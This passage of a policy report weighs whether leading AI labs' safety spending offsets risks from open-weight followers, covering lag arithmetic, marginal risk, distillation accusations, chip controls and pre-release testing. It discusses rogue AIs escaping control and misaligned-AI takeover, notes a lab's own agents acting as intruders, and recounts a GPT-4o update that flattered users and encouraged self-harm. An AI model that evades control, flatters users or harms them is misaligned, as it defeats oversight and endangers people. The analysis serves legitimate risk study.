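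A simple website whose owner can approve every change is close to the easiest possible case. Brockman also has products to sell, though he tells readers to consider competitors' tools too. He hopes more broadly that AI will eventually give defenders the advantage, because models could write far more secure code and prove its security mathematically.

Much of this work falls to people outside the leading laboratories. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, for instance, recommends that Congress fund security for open-source software, small businesses and local utilities. A leading laboratory can issue warnings and supply tools, but others have to install the patches or stockpile the supplies. The third step therefore supports spending on warnings and shared defences more strongly than spending on the leaders' own models.

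### When a head start is enough

A head start helps only if it is long enough, if somebody notices the danger in time and if defenders act on the warning. Let *L* be the lag, *n* the time the leader takes to notice a danger, *r* the time before defenders start work and *f* the time they need to finish. Defences are ready before followers arrive only if

*n* + *r* + *f* ≤ *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lag is six months and that noticing the danger and getting defenders started take a month each. Defenders then have four months left, which is plenty for a web browser that updates itself but far too little for a water utility that needs two years to replace its control system. If the leader spent enough on testing to notice the danger immediately, the utility would gain only one month. Safety spending at the leading laboratories mostly shortens *n* and perhaps *r*, but the main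 constraint on slow-moving defenders is *f*.

The lag may be short. Brockman puts the latest open-weight models only "a few months behind the frontier" in hacking ability. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that by June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believed that such abilities could be limited to well-meaning users. Anthropic had announced Mythos less than three months earlier and let only selected organisations use it. Just Security reports that at least one group nevertheless gained unauthorised access through a vendor, with almost no lag.

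Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said AI development may have to slow down so that society can "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Toner also concedes that the buffer could be too short, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years.

The danger can sometimes be noticed before it exists, which would make *n* negative. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%.

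However, a test score doesn't show everything a model will do. Brockman admits that the Hugging Face attack showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities, even though few organisations were better placed to judge them. By the time he wrote this, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. It has not said who now signs off on such assessments, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

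Acting on the warning is even harder. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos and other new models greatly sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

### Whether stronger models can police weaker ones

The leaders would not need to finish their safety work before followers catch up if their newest models could limit the harm done with older ones. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader could find software flaws before attackers do. They suggest it could also run more copies of its model than an attacker, or run them faster, which would help even if the models were equally good. Toner thinks this approach can work "to some extent in some cases".

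Using a superior model for defence should work best on maintained software, where a flaw stops being useful to attackers once users have installed the fix. But OpenAI's own plan notes that criminals already get real help from middling models, and that many of their targets are outdated systems or organisations that patch irregularly. A superior model does not protect a hospital computer that nobody updates, and attackers can search for such computers.

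Biology is less promising. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. A cure would also need testing, manufacture and distribution, which all take longer than deploying software.

Karnofsky extends the idea to AI systems that escape human control. He expects that several responsible companies' AIs could detect and counter rogue ones, since the side with 90% of the resources usually wins. That assumes the companies can trust their own AIs, but in the Hugging Face attack the intruders were a leading lab's own agents. It also assumes that no rogue system can do irreversible damage before the companies' AIs catch it.

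### Misuse and loss of control

For most kinds of misuse, an older model is enough, so the leaders' safeguards only delay a determined attacker. Loss of control may be different. A more capable system has more ways to evade its operators, and if the most capable system in the world goes wrong, nobody has a stronger one to stop it. Motives also differ, since someone who wants to build a weapon wants the safeguards removed, but hardly any developer wants a disobedient AI. A cheap and reliable way to prevent disobedience could therefore spread much more easily than refusals do. The view's first two steps are thus stronger for loss of control than for misuse.

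The third step is weaker. Toner explicitly excludes loss of control from the argument for adaptation buffers, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a 2026 draft plan by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, describes another way a leader might use its head start. They imagine a responsible company that is 1–12 months ahead. Once its AIs can take over both AI research and safety research, the company stops making them more capable overall and uses most of its lead to have them do safety work.

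If the company finds a solution that takes few resources to adopt, it shares the solution with its competitors, who use it. If the solution takes many resources, competitors who are racing hard will reject it and will probably end up with rogue AI. The leader would then have to outrun them, sabotage them or get governments to restrain them. Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even under this plan.

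Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei is more optimistic and thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. But he also says that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). By his own figures, the leaders' head start alone probably wouldn't provide the time he wants, and he too calls for coordination between companies and countries.

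### What would refute the view

The first step would fail if serious dangers regularly appeared in followers' models, or in small specialised ones, before the leaders had met them. The record on software flaws suggests that leaders meet dangers first, so a counterexample is more likely to come from biological design tools. The strongest evidence against the second step would be that competitors ignore published safety methods that are cheap but bring no commercial benefit.

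Evidence on the third would come from how attacks succeed. If criminals using older models keep getting in through flaws that the leading labs' models found and reported months earlier, the warnings came in time but too few people acted on them. A controlled trial could test the claim about policing more directly by giving defenders the newest model and attackers one from six months before, on networks as poorly maintained as real ones. If the attackers regularly won, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

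On loss of control, the view would be seriously weakened if a model well behind the frontier escaped and the leading labs' systems couldn't contain it. It would also be seriously weakened if the leading labs' own models became harder to control as safety budgets grew, because other developers would then have no working method to adopt.

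## The view that open release is itself a source of safety

In the first two views, open-weight models are a source of risk that safety work elsewhere has to offset. A third view is that publishing a model's weights adds to the world's safety effort, because many more people can study the model and use it to defend themselves.

The most prominent statement of this view is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), describes it as an attempt to prevent US government limits on open-weight models. The letter began with 35 signatories (Krikorian, *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, 2026), and a later version lists about 270. They include chip makers such as Nvidia, cloud companies such as Amazon, investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and model developers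 such as Meta and Mistral. Google and OpenAI also signed, but Anthropic did not.

Most of the letter is about competition, cost and American leadership. On safety, the signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, for three reasons. First, a broad community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Second, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Third, closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, which is more dangerous if society relies on only a few of them.

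Many signatories would profit from wide use of open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, cloud companies rent out those chips, and start-ups build products on open models to avoid paying the leading developers' prices. Mozilla also signed the letter. Its technology chief, Krikorian, cites a Mozilla estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money, and he calls that gap "the prize".

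Some people without a model to sell hold similar views. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss earlier tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Anyone has been able to download such tools for years, and they became central to defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor is also a fellow at Mozilla, so he has some connection to the signatories.

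Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion is more cautious than the letter's. They accept that attackers gained a large advantage for a time in the internet's early years, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Like Toner, they mainly want governments to invest in society's defences rather than try to keep capable models out of circulation. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it had to use GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in.

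### Research that no laboratory's budget shows

When a university group finds a weakness in an open-weight model, the university and its funders pay for the work, so a tally of AI companies' safety budgets leaves it out. In the earlier invented budgets, five leaders and twenty followers spent 120 units between them. Suppose outside researchers do another 30 units of work on open models and publish all of it, bringing the total to 150. If the companies spend only on protecting their own models, only those 30 units could help guard against harm from every developer's models.

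*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026, gives some idea of how much of this research exists. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* covers 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, with an AI model doing most of the labelling. Among 330 papers with usable information about the models they studied, the split was as follows:

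| Models used | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Open-weight only | 25.8% |
| Both open-weight and closed | 64.2% |
| Closed only, through an API | 8.2% |
| A company's internal models only | 1.8% |

Nine in ten papers therefore used at least one open-weight model. Among contributions whose authors' employers were known, nearly two-thirds had no author from a frontier laboratory. But frontier laboratories contributed to 52% of the most cited work, and the share of papers using only open-weight models fell to 12.9% in that group. The dataset also leaves out unpublished research inside companies, so it probably overstates the share of work done outside frontier laboratories.

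Researchers who only prompt an open-weight model could often use a closed one instead. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined more than 250 papers that required access to model weights. The papers covered AI generally, not just safety. Of eight ways to use a model, five were possible only with the weights, and two more, retraining a model for a particular task and examining its internals, mostly required them. The eighth, prompting, did not, and it was almost all that researchers with closed models did. Nearly 90% of the papers that needed weights had academic authors.

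The leading companies benefit from this work too. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques that others developed on open ones.

So the uncounted investment is real and probably substantial, though a count of papers can't be turned into a sum of money. It is less clear how much of it depends on the *next* release. In the LessWrong analysis, 64% of contributions needed either no model or only models well short of the frontier, so much of that research could probably continue on models that are already public. But stronger models materially improved most of the work on evaluating models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model near the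 frontier.

Outsiders could also study weights that the public can't download. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez call for independent institutions where trusted researchers could examine closed models' internals under rules that the companies don't set. They support open science but don't think calling for open weights is a real answer without solving the safety problem. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski similarly proposes a well-funded "research commons", arguing that safety comes from many people finding and correcting errors. If such access produced as much research as public release does, the first of the letter's three reasons would be much weaker.

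### Marginal risk

Even if open release helps research, it also helps some attackers. People usually judge how much by marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as web search. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) first applied this idea to open models, and only to deliberate misuse. For example, an open model that explains how a disease spreads adds little risk if Wikipedia explains it equally well.

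Kapoor and colleagues' framework for assessing the risk from open models has six steps. An analyst first names a specific threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models increase the risk. The fifth is to ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and the last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could establish on its own that open models had increased the risk, though this doesn't make the studies wrong.

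The framework can count against open release as well as for it. Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, because good tools already existed and defenders could use the models too. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so the judgement needs redoing. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Someone with no expertise can use a modified open model to make such images of a particular person, and some of these models run on a phone.

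Kapoor and colleagues also note that the framework covers only known threats and provides no way to weigh a release's risks against its benefits, so it can't settle by itself whether to release a model. Still, the idea caught on quickly. By January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

Assessing marginal risk works well when a model duplicates others. In the earlier example of ten followers whose models were interchangeable to an attacker, the first created the risk and the other nine added almost none. The approach works less well when each new model is slightly more capable than the last.

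### How a chain of releases can pass every test

The main reply to this way of judging releases is the warning from Bengio and colleagues that small additions to risk can add up, and simple arithmetic shows how. Let *R*_0 be the risk before any of the releases and *R*_k the risk after release number k. The marginal risk of that release is

*m*_k = *R*_k − *R*_(k−1).

Suppose developers may release a model whenever *m*_k is no more than some limit *ε*. After *n* releases, the total is

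*R*_n = *R*_0 + *m*_1 + *m*_2 + … + *m*_n,

which can be as high as *R*_0 + *nε*. The rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps.

In an example with invented numbers, the risk of a certain kind of catastrophe starts at 0.5% a year, the limit on added risk is 0.1 percentage points, and each release adds 0.09 points.

| Release | Risk afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
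|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.59% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0.77% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Fourth | 0.86% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Tenth | 1.40% | 0.09 | 0.90 |

All ten releases pass, and the risk nearly triples. A developer that went straight to the tenth model would have added 0.9 points at once and failed by a wide margin, though the final risk would have been the same. If developers instead had to measure added risk from the original level and could add no more than 0.3 points in total, the fourth release would fail.

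No single developer has to make all ten releases. Two rivals can take turns, each pointing out that the other's latest model is nearly as capable. A developer can also find that its open model is only as capable as a closed one, but overlook the filters and monitoring that make the closed model harder to misuse. An analyst using Kapoor and colleagues' framework would catch this mistake, because the framework requires examining how well the closed model's defences work.

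*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers already use many different baselines, and warns of a "boiling frog" effect in which total risk climbs unnoticed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to base the decision on an open release on comparison with the previous one.

Defenders of marginal risk have two good answers. The first is that the total rises only if defences don't keep up. If better patching and screening remove 0.09 points between releases, the risk returns to 0.5% each time. The fifth step of the framework covers this, so the objection applies mainly to people who skip that step.

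The other answer is based on the choice the developer actually faces. If nine models are already public, withholding the tenth prevents only 0.09 points of risk. A fixed baseline would forbid this release because of risk that other developers added. That may be unfair to the tenth developer, but if each developer counts only the risk it adds, nobody is responsible for the total. Limiting the total therefore requires an agreement among developers or a rule that binds them all.

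### The example of open-source software

The letter's signatories also cite the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, as proof that openness can be more secure than secrecy. In software, someone reads the code and finds a flaw, a maintainer writes a fix, and users install the update.

Open weights fit this pattern less well. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay supports the instinct behind the letter but calls downloadable weights alone "open distribution", because outsiders still can't see how the developer built the model. Programmers can often fix a software bug by rewriting a few lines, but a model's unwanted behavior usually depends on a vast number of parameters, and correcting it tends to take more training.

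Getting a fix to users is also harder with open models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company could not have withdrawn in the same way. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer of an open model can't count on others to adopt its fixes.

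Nobody can recall old copies of a program either, but flawed software usually endangers the people who run it, so they have good reason to update. A hospital whose AI agent deletes records by mistake has the same reason to update. Someone using a model to plan an attack, however, has reason to keep the old copy because it will help them. The software example is therefore a fairly good guide to accidents and misaligned behaviour, which users want to get rid of, but a poor guide to misuse.

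Companies that run their own copy of an open model don't depend on another company's service, which removes one single point of failure. But Bengio and colleagues note that whoever builds on a model inherits its flaws. A very popular open model could therefore become a shared weakness. Kapoor and colleagues expect customisation to reduce this danger, because models modified in different ways are less likely to fail in the same way.

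### Whether wide access helps defenders more

Three days after the letter, Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models.

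Krikorian's article gives a partial answer, which is that a company can cut off only its own customers, and a criminal can use someone else's open model. This marginal-risk argument works only for abilities that open models already have. When an ability exists only in closed models, the first open release makes a large difference.

Whether open release improves safety may differ between software and biology, as may whether stronger models can police weaker ones. Fuzzers are good evidence for the signatories' view when it comes to software whose owners test and repair it, but they provide little evidence about biology.

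Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Testers could retrain a model to remove its refusals and measure how much it then helps an attacker, which would be strong evidence of the benefit to attackers. They would learn much less about the benefit to defenders, because that depends on what thousands of organisations do with the model after its release.

For software, researchers could track break-ins and repairs after an open-weight model matches a closed one at finding flaws. If defenders who lacked access to the closed model then repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them, that would support the letter. If break-ins rise and repairs don't keep pace, that would support Amodei's view. For biology, waiting for attacks would be reckless, so researchers would have to use controlled studies to compare how much a model speeds up each stage of making a weapon and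 of producing a countermeasure.

The claim about safeguards is easier to check, because researchers could trace the safeguards developers now use back to the work that produced them and count how many came from outsiders who needed downloadable weights.

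## The view that the spread should be slowed

In his reply to the open letter, Amodei also took a fourth view, proposing ways to slow the spread of dangerous capability without banning open weights. He wants to extend the months before followers catch up, which Toner wants society to use well.

In the statement, which Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei describes two fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He also fears that someone will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or biological attack, or that the model itself will be seriously misaligned. He argues that stopping US companies from using Chinese open-weight models would help with neither, because a model trained in secret for the Chinese army need not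 have open weights and attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Instead, he proposes that governments should:

- stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling and other workarounds
- deter industrial-scale distillation
- require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Chip limits and action against distillation would lengthen the time followers take to catch up, while testing would mostly reduce the risk from a follower's model once it exists. Amodei intends the chip limits mainly to address his greater fear and says they help with misuse and misalignment only indirectly, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law.

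### How much time the measures could buy

The invented example from the start of the report, in which efficiency improves tenfold a year, gives a rough idea of the time at stake. Suppose the leader has *G* times as much computing power as the follower, distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of *k*, and efficiency improves *g*-fold a year. The follower's lag in years is then

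*L* = log(*G*/*k*) / log *g*.

Chip limits raise *G*, and action against distillation lowers *k*. With *g* at 10, the lag changes as follows:

| Situation | *G* | *k* | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower distils | 10 | 3 | 6.3 months |
| Follower distils but has half the chips | 20 | 3 | 9.9 months |
| Follower can't distil | 10 | 1 | 12 months |
| Follower can't distil and has half the chips | 20 | 1 | 15.6 months |

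The lag in the first row is not far from the real one, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts at an average of four months overall and six to seven months for hacking. In this example, stopping distillation adds 5.7 months to the lag and halving the follower's chips adds 3.6. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same steps would add 12 and 7.6 months, because the follower would take longer to make up for what it had lost.

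In both cases the delay is a fixed number of months, and it grows only if the gap in computing power keeps widening. Capability X still becomes cheap eventually. A software company that needed ten months to prepare would be too late in the first row but ready well in time in the last. The water utility from the earlier example, which needed two years, would be too late in all four rows.

Testing gives someone the chance to require a fix, or to stop a release, before anyone can download the weights. It doesn't appear in the formula, but it could lower the risk from each follower. In the earlier worked example, cutting that risk from 0.5% to 0.1% a year for each of ten followers lowered the total from 5.2% to 1.3%.

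### What the leading laboratories allege

Complaints about distillation go back at least to 2024. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out of OpenAI's API that year, and Google has since reported similar attempts against its Gemini models.

The most detailed accusation came on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese laboratories had held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

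| Company | Alleged exchanges | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence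 from internet addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies, but it did not publish the records behind its conclusions.

In July 2026 the US government also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies claimed that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

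Moonshot responds that the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and its own Kimi K3 were too few to train a state-of-the-art model, the blogger ignacyr reports in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out that the company used them in the last stage of training, or used answers from older Claude models. However, ignacyr notes that the White House offered the public no proof.

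Much of the reply has come from the Chinese government, whose embassy called an earlier White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claims that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Chinese officials were milder at a private meeting in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

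Nobody disputes that some distillation takes place, because Chinese researchers describe it in their own papers. A Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, carried by AsiaOne, describes a project in which a Shanghai university team selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), an earlier Reuters review, found that military researchers had also trained systems on American models' answers, which is relevant to Amodei's greater fear.

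### How much of the followers' progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* is the most careful attempt to estimate the effect's size. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI asks what could make up for that gap. Inventing better methods is unlikely to close it, since rich laboratories can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Copying published ideas helps, but the leaders do that too, whereas distillation mostly helps the laboratory that is behind.

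There is little evidence on how much distillation helps. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. In the formula above, a threefold saving removes a little under half of the lag that a tenfold gap would cause, and a sixfold saving removes more than three-quarters. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving is therefore compatible with distillation being either the main reason for the followers' progress or one of several.

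Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which works out at roughly 7,700 per exchange. At the same rate, Moonshot would have obtained about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek just over 1 billion. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into another model. The case that Claude's answers made a large difference is therefore much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, although Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service.

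Nathan Lambert, who studies how developers train open models, doubts that distillation is the major factor. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, he points out that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by extending the later stages of training. Those stages were mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. A developer can't copy the practice tasks, or the software that runs them at scale, from another model's answers. Lambert gives more weight to the speed of release, estimating that Z.ai publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. The leaders' unreleased models are therefore probably much better than a comparison of public ones suggests.

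The best evidence for Amodei's side appeared in late November, when Z.ai missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, the leaders can lengthen the lag somewhat without any new law. But this is one anonymous account of one model, and in the same week Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which the company says matches models three or four times its size.

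### Where legitimate distillation ends

Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. It objects to competitors distilling its models without permission and through false accounts. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, similarly calls legitimate distillation that produces smaller, more efficient models vital to open innovation, and distinguishes it from large, covert campaigns to take proprietary technology.

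Distillation is hard to distinguish from ordinary use in practice. A single request for a careful data analysis looks like any other customer's, and Anthropic recognises a campaign only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It has responded partly by tightening checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which distillers had most often exploited. Outside safety researchers also use these routes to reach closed models, so protection against distillation can reduce outside safety work that does not appear in any laboratory's budget.

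Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer that wants coding skill has no reason to collect refusals. But a follower that trained its model without distillation would also have to add its own safeguards. Stopping distillation would delay the follower's model without making it safer.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that critics consider Anthropic an awkward messenger for accusations about distillation after it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement may be embarrassing for Anthropic, but it is irrelevant to whether distillation shortens the lag.

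### Chip controls

Distillation weakens chip controls by letting a follower do more with few chips, but Anthropic points out that extracting and using another model's answers on a large scale also takes advanced chips.

American policy on chip sales has been unsteady. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. David Sacks, then his AI czar, had backed the idea as a way to compete with Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Within days, however, Sacks said China was rejecting the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). The administration approved the sales in January with conditions, but in late April the commerce secretary indicated that nothing had shipped, as *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* reports.

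Chinese companies had also been renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad, which did not require importing them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts their access to large amounts of this computing power by requiring licences. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing altogether, and that the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. A company's latest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. Doubling the interval therefore adds about three months to the typical lag, plus whatever time the company loses to slower research.

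These forecasts were made by anonymous insiders a week after the rule began, but they suggest that computing power constrains the followers closest to the leaders. It is less clear how long this will last. Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies are unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years. It is less certain about the longer run, because Chinese companies may smuggle or rent chips and China's own chipmaking may catch up.

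The controls also don't affect followers in the United States or allied countries, or weights that are already public. They could even reduce safety effort at the companies they do affect. A reader of Interconnects wondered how much computing power Chinese laboratories, which are all short of it, can spare for safety testing. If a company short of chips cuts testing first, its model will arrive later but be more dangerous.

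### Testing that leaves out open models

Amodei's third measure bears most directly on a follower's risk, and current US policy falls far short of it. In the summer of 2026, the White House agreed a testing framework with AI companies under which they can choose to submit closed models for government review before release, on agreed security terms. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that open models fall outside the framework, that its text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release, and that the White House doesn't plan to publish it.

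The framework therefore covers the models over which developers already have the most control. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, says it is a mechanism for cooperation before release and was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Kyle Chan of Brookings says the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. In the earlier worked example, the total risk was still 4.9% a year with perfect testing of three leaders, because almost all of it came from the ten followers.

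Governments can test an open model once it is public. Axios reports that British and American government testers jointly evaluated K3 in July and found its hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models. Such a result helps defenders know what to expect, but nobody could have recalled the weights if the testers had found something alarming.

Testing only the leaders' models may also shorten the lag before followers release equally good ones. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and tests it until April, and a follower finishes an equally good one in July and releases it at once. The follower is six months behind in ability, but the public sees a gap of three months. If the follower also had to test for three months, the public would see the full six-month gap. Lambert thinks this difference in how long developers wait to release finished models is probably the largest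 reason Chinese models look so close to the frontier.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because China has its own interest in preventing them. Sacks says that China will not adopt the same constraints.

### Whether the measures protect incumbents

Sacks's main objection is that Anthropic is pursuing "regulatory capture", using fear of AI to obtain rules that only a company like Anthropic can easily meet. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes an exchange between Sacks and Amodei in August. After Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to favour rules that slow the largest companies and exempt smaller ones, such as those with low revenue or low spending on training. Sacks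 then predicted that any AI regulator would resemble the American offices that issue driving licences, with long queues for model approval. He also called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. Large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to meet than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has over 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

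Still, Amodei's exemptions create a problem for his argument. In the invented example from the beginning, a rule that covered only training runs above $100 million would miss new models with Capability X from the second year on. Exempting small companies answers Sacks but leaves out some of the developers the pessimists worry about most. In his July statement, Amodei uses a different criterion, whether a model is "sufficiently capable". That avoids this problem, but any small company that builds a dangerous model would have to pay for testing.

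Anthropic would profit from some of these measures, because chip limits hold back its Chinese rivals and action against distillation protects a product it sells. Opponents of the measures have interests too, since Nvidia would sell more chips without export controls. These interests don't determine whether the measures reduce risk, but they are a good reason for an independent body to set the tests and thresholds.

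### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, which the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations completed in July 2025 and reissued in February 2026, proposes options between publishing a model's weights to everyone and withholding them from everyone. Under this proposal, the safer a developer can show a model to be, the more openly the developer may release it.

Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a defined danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as the medical database UK Biobank gives its data only to approved users who meet security standards. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements. Government AI safety institutes would help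 set the thresholds and tests, and the developer would have to make a structured argument, with evidence, that its release met them.

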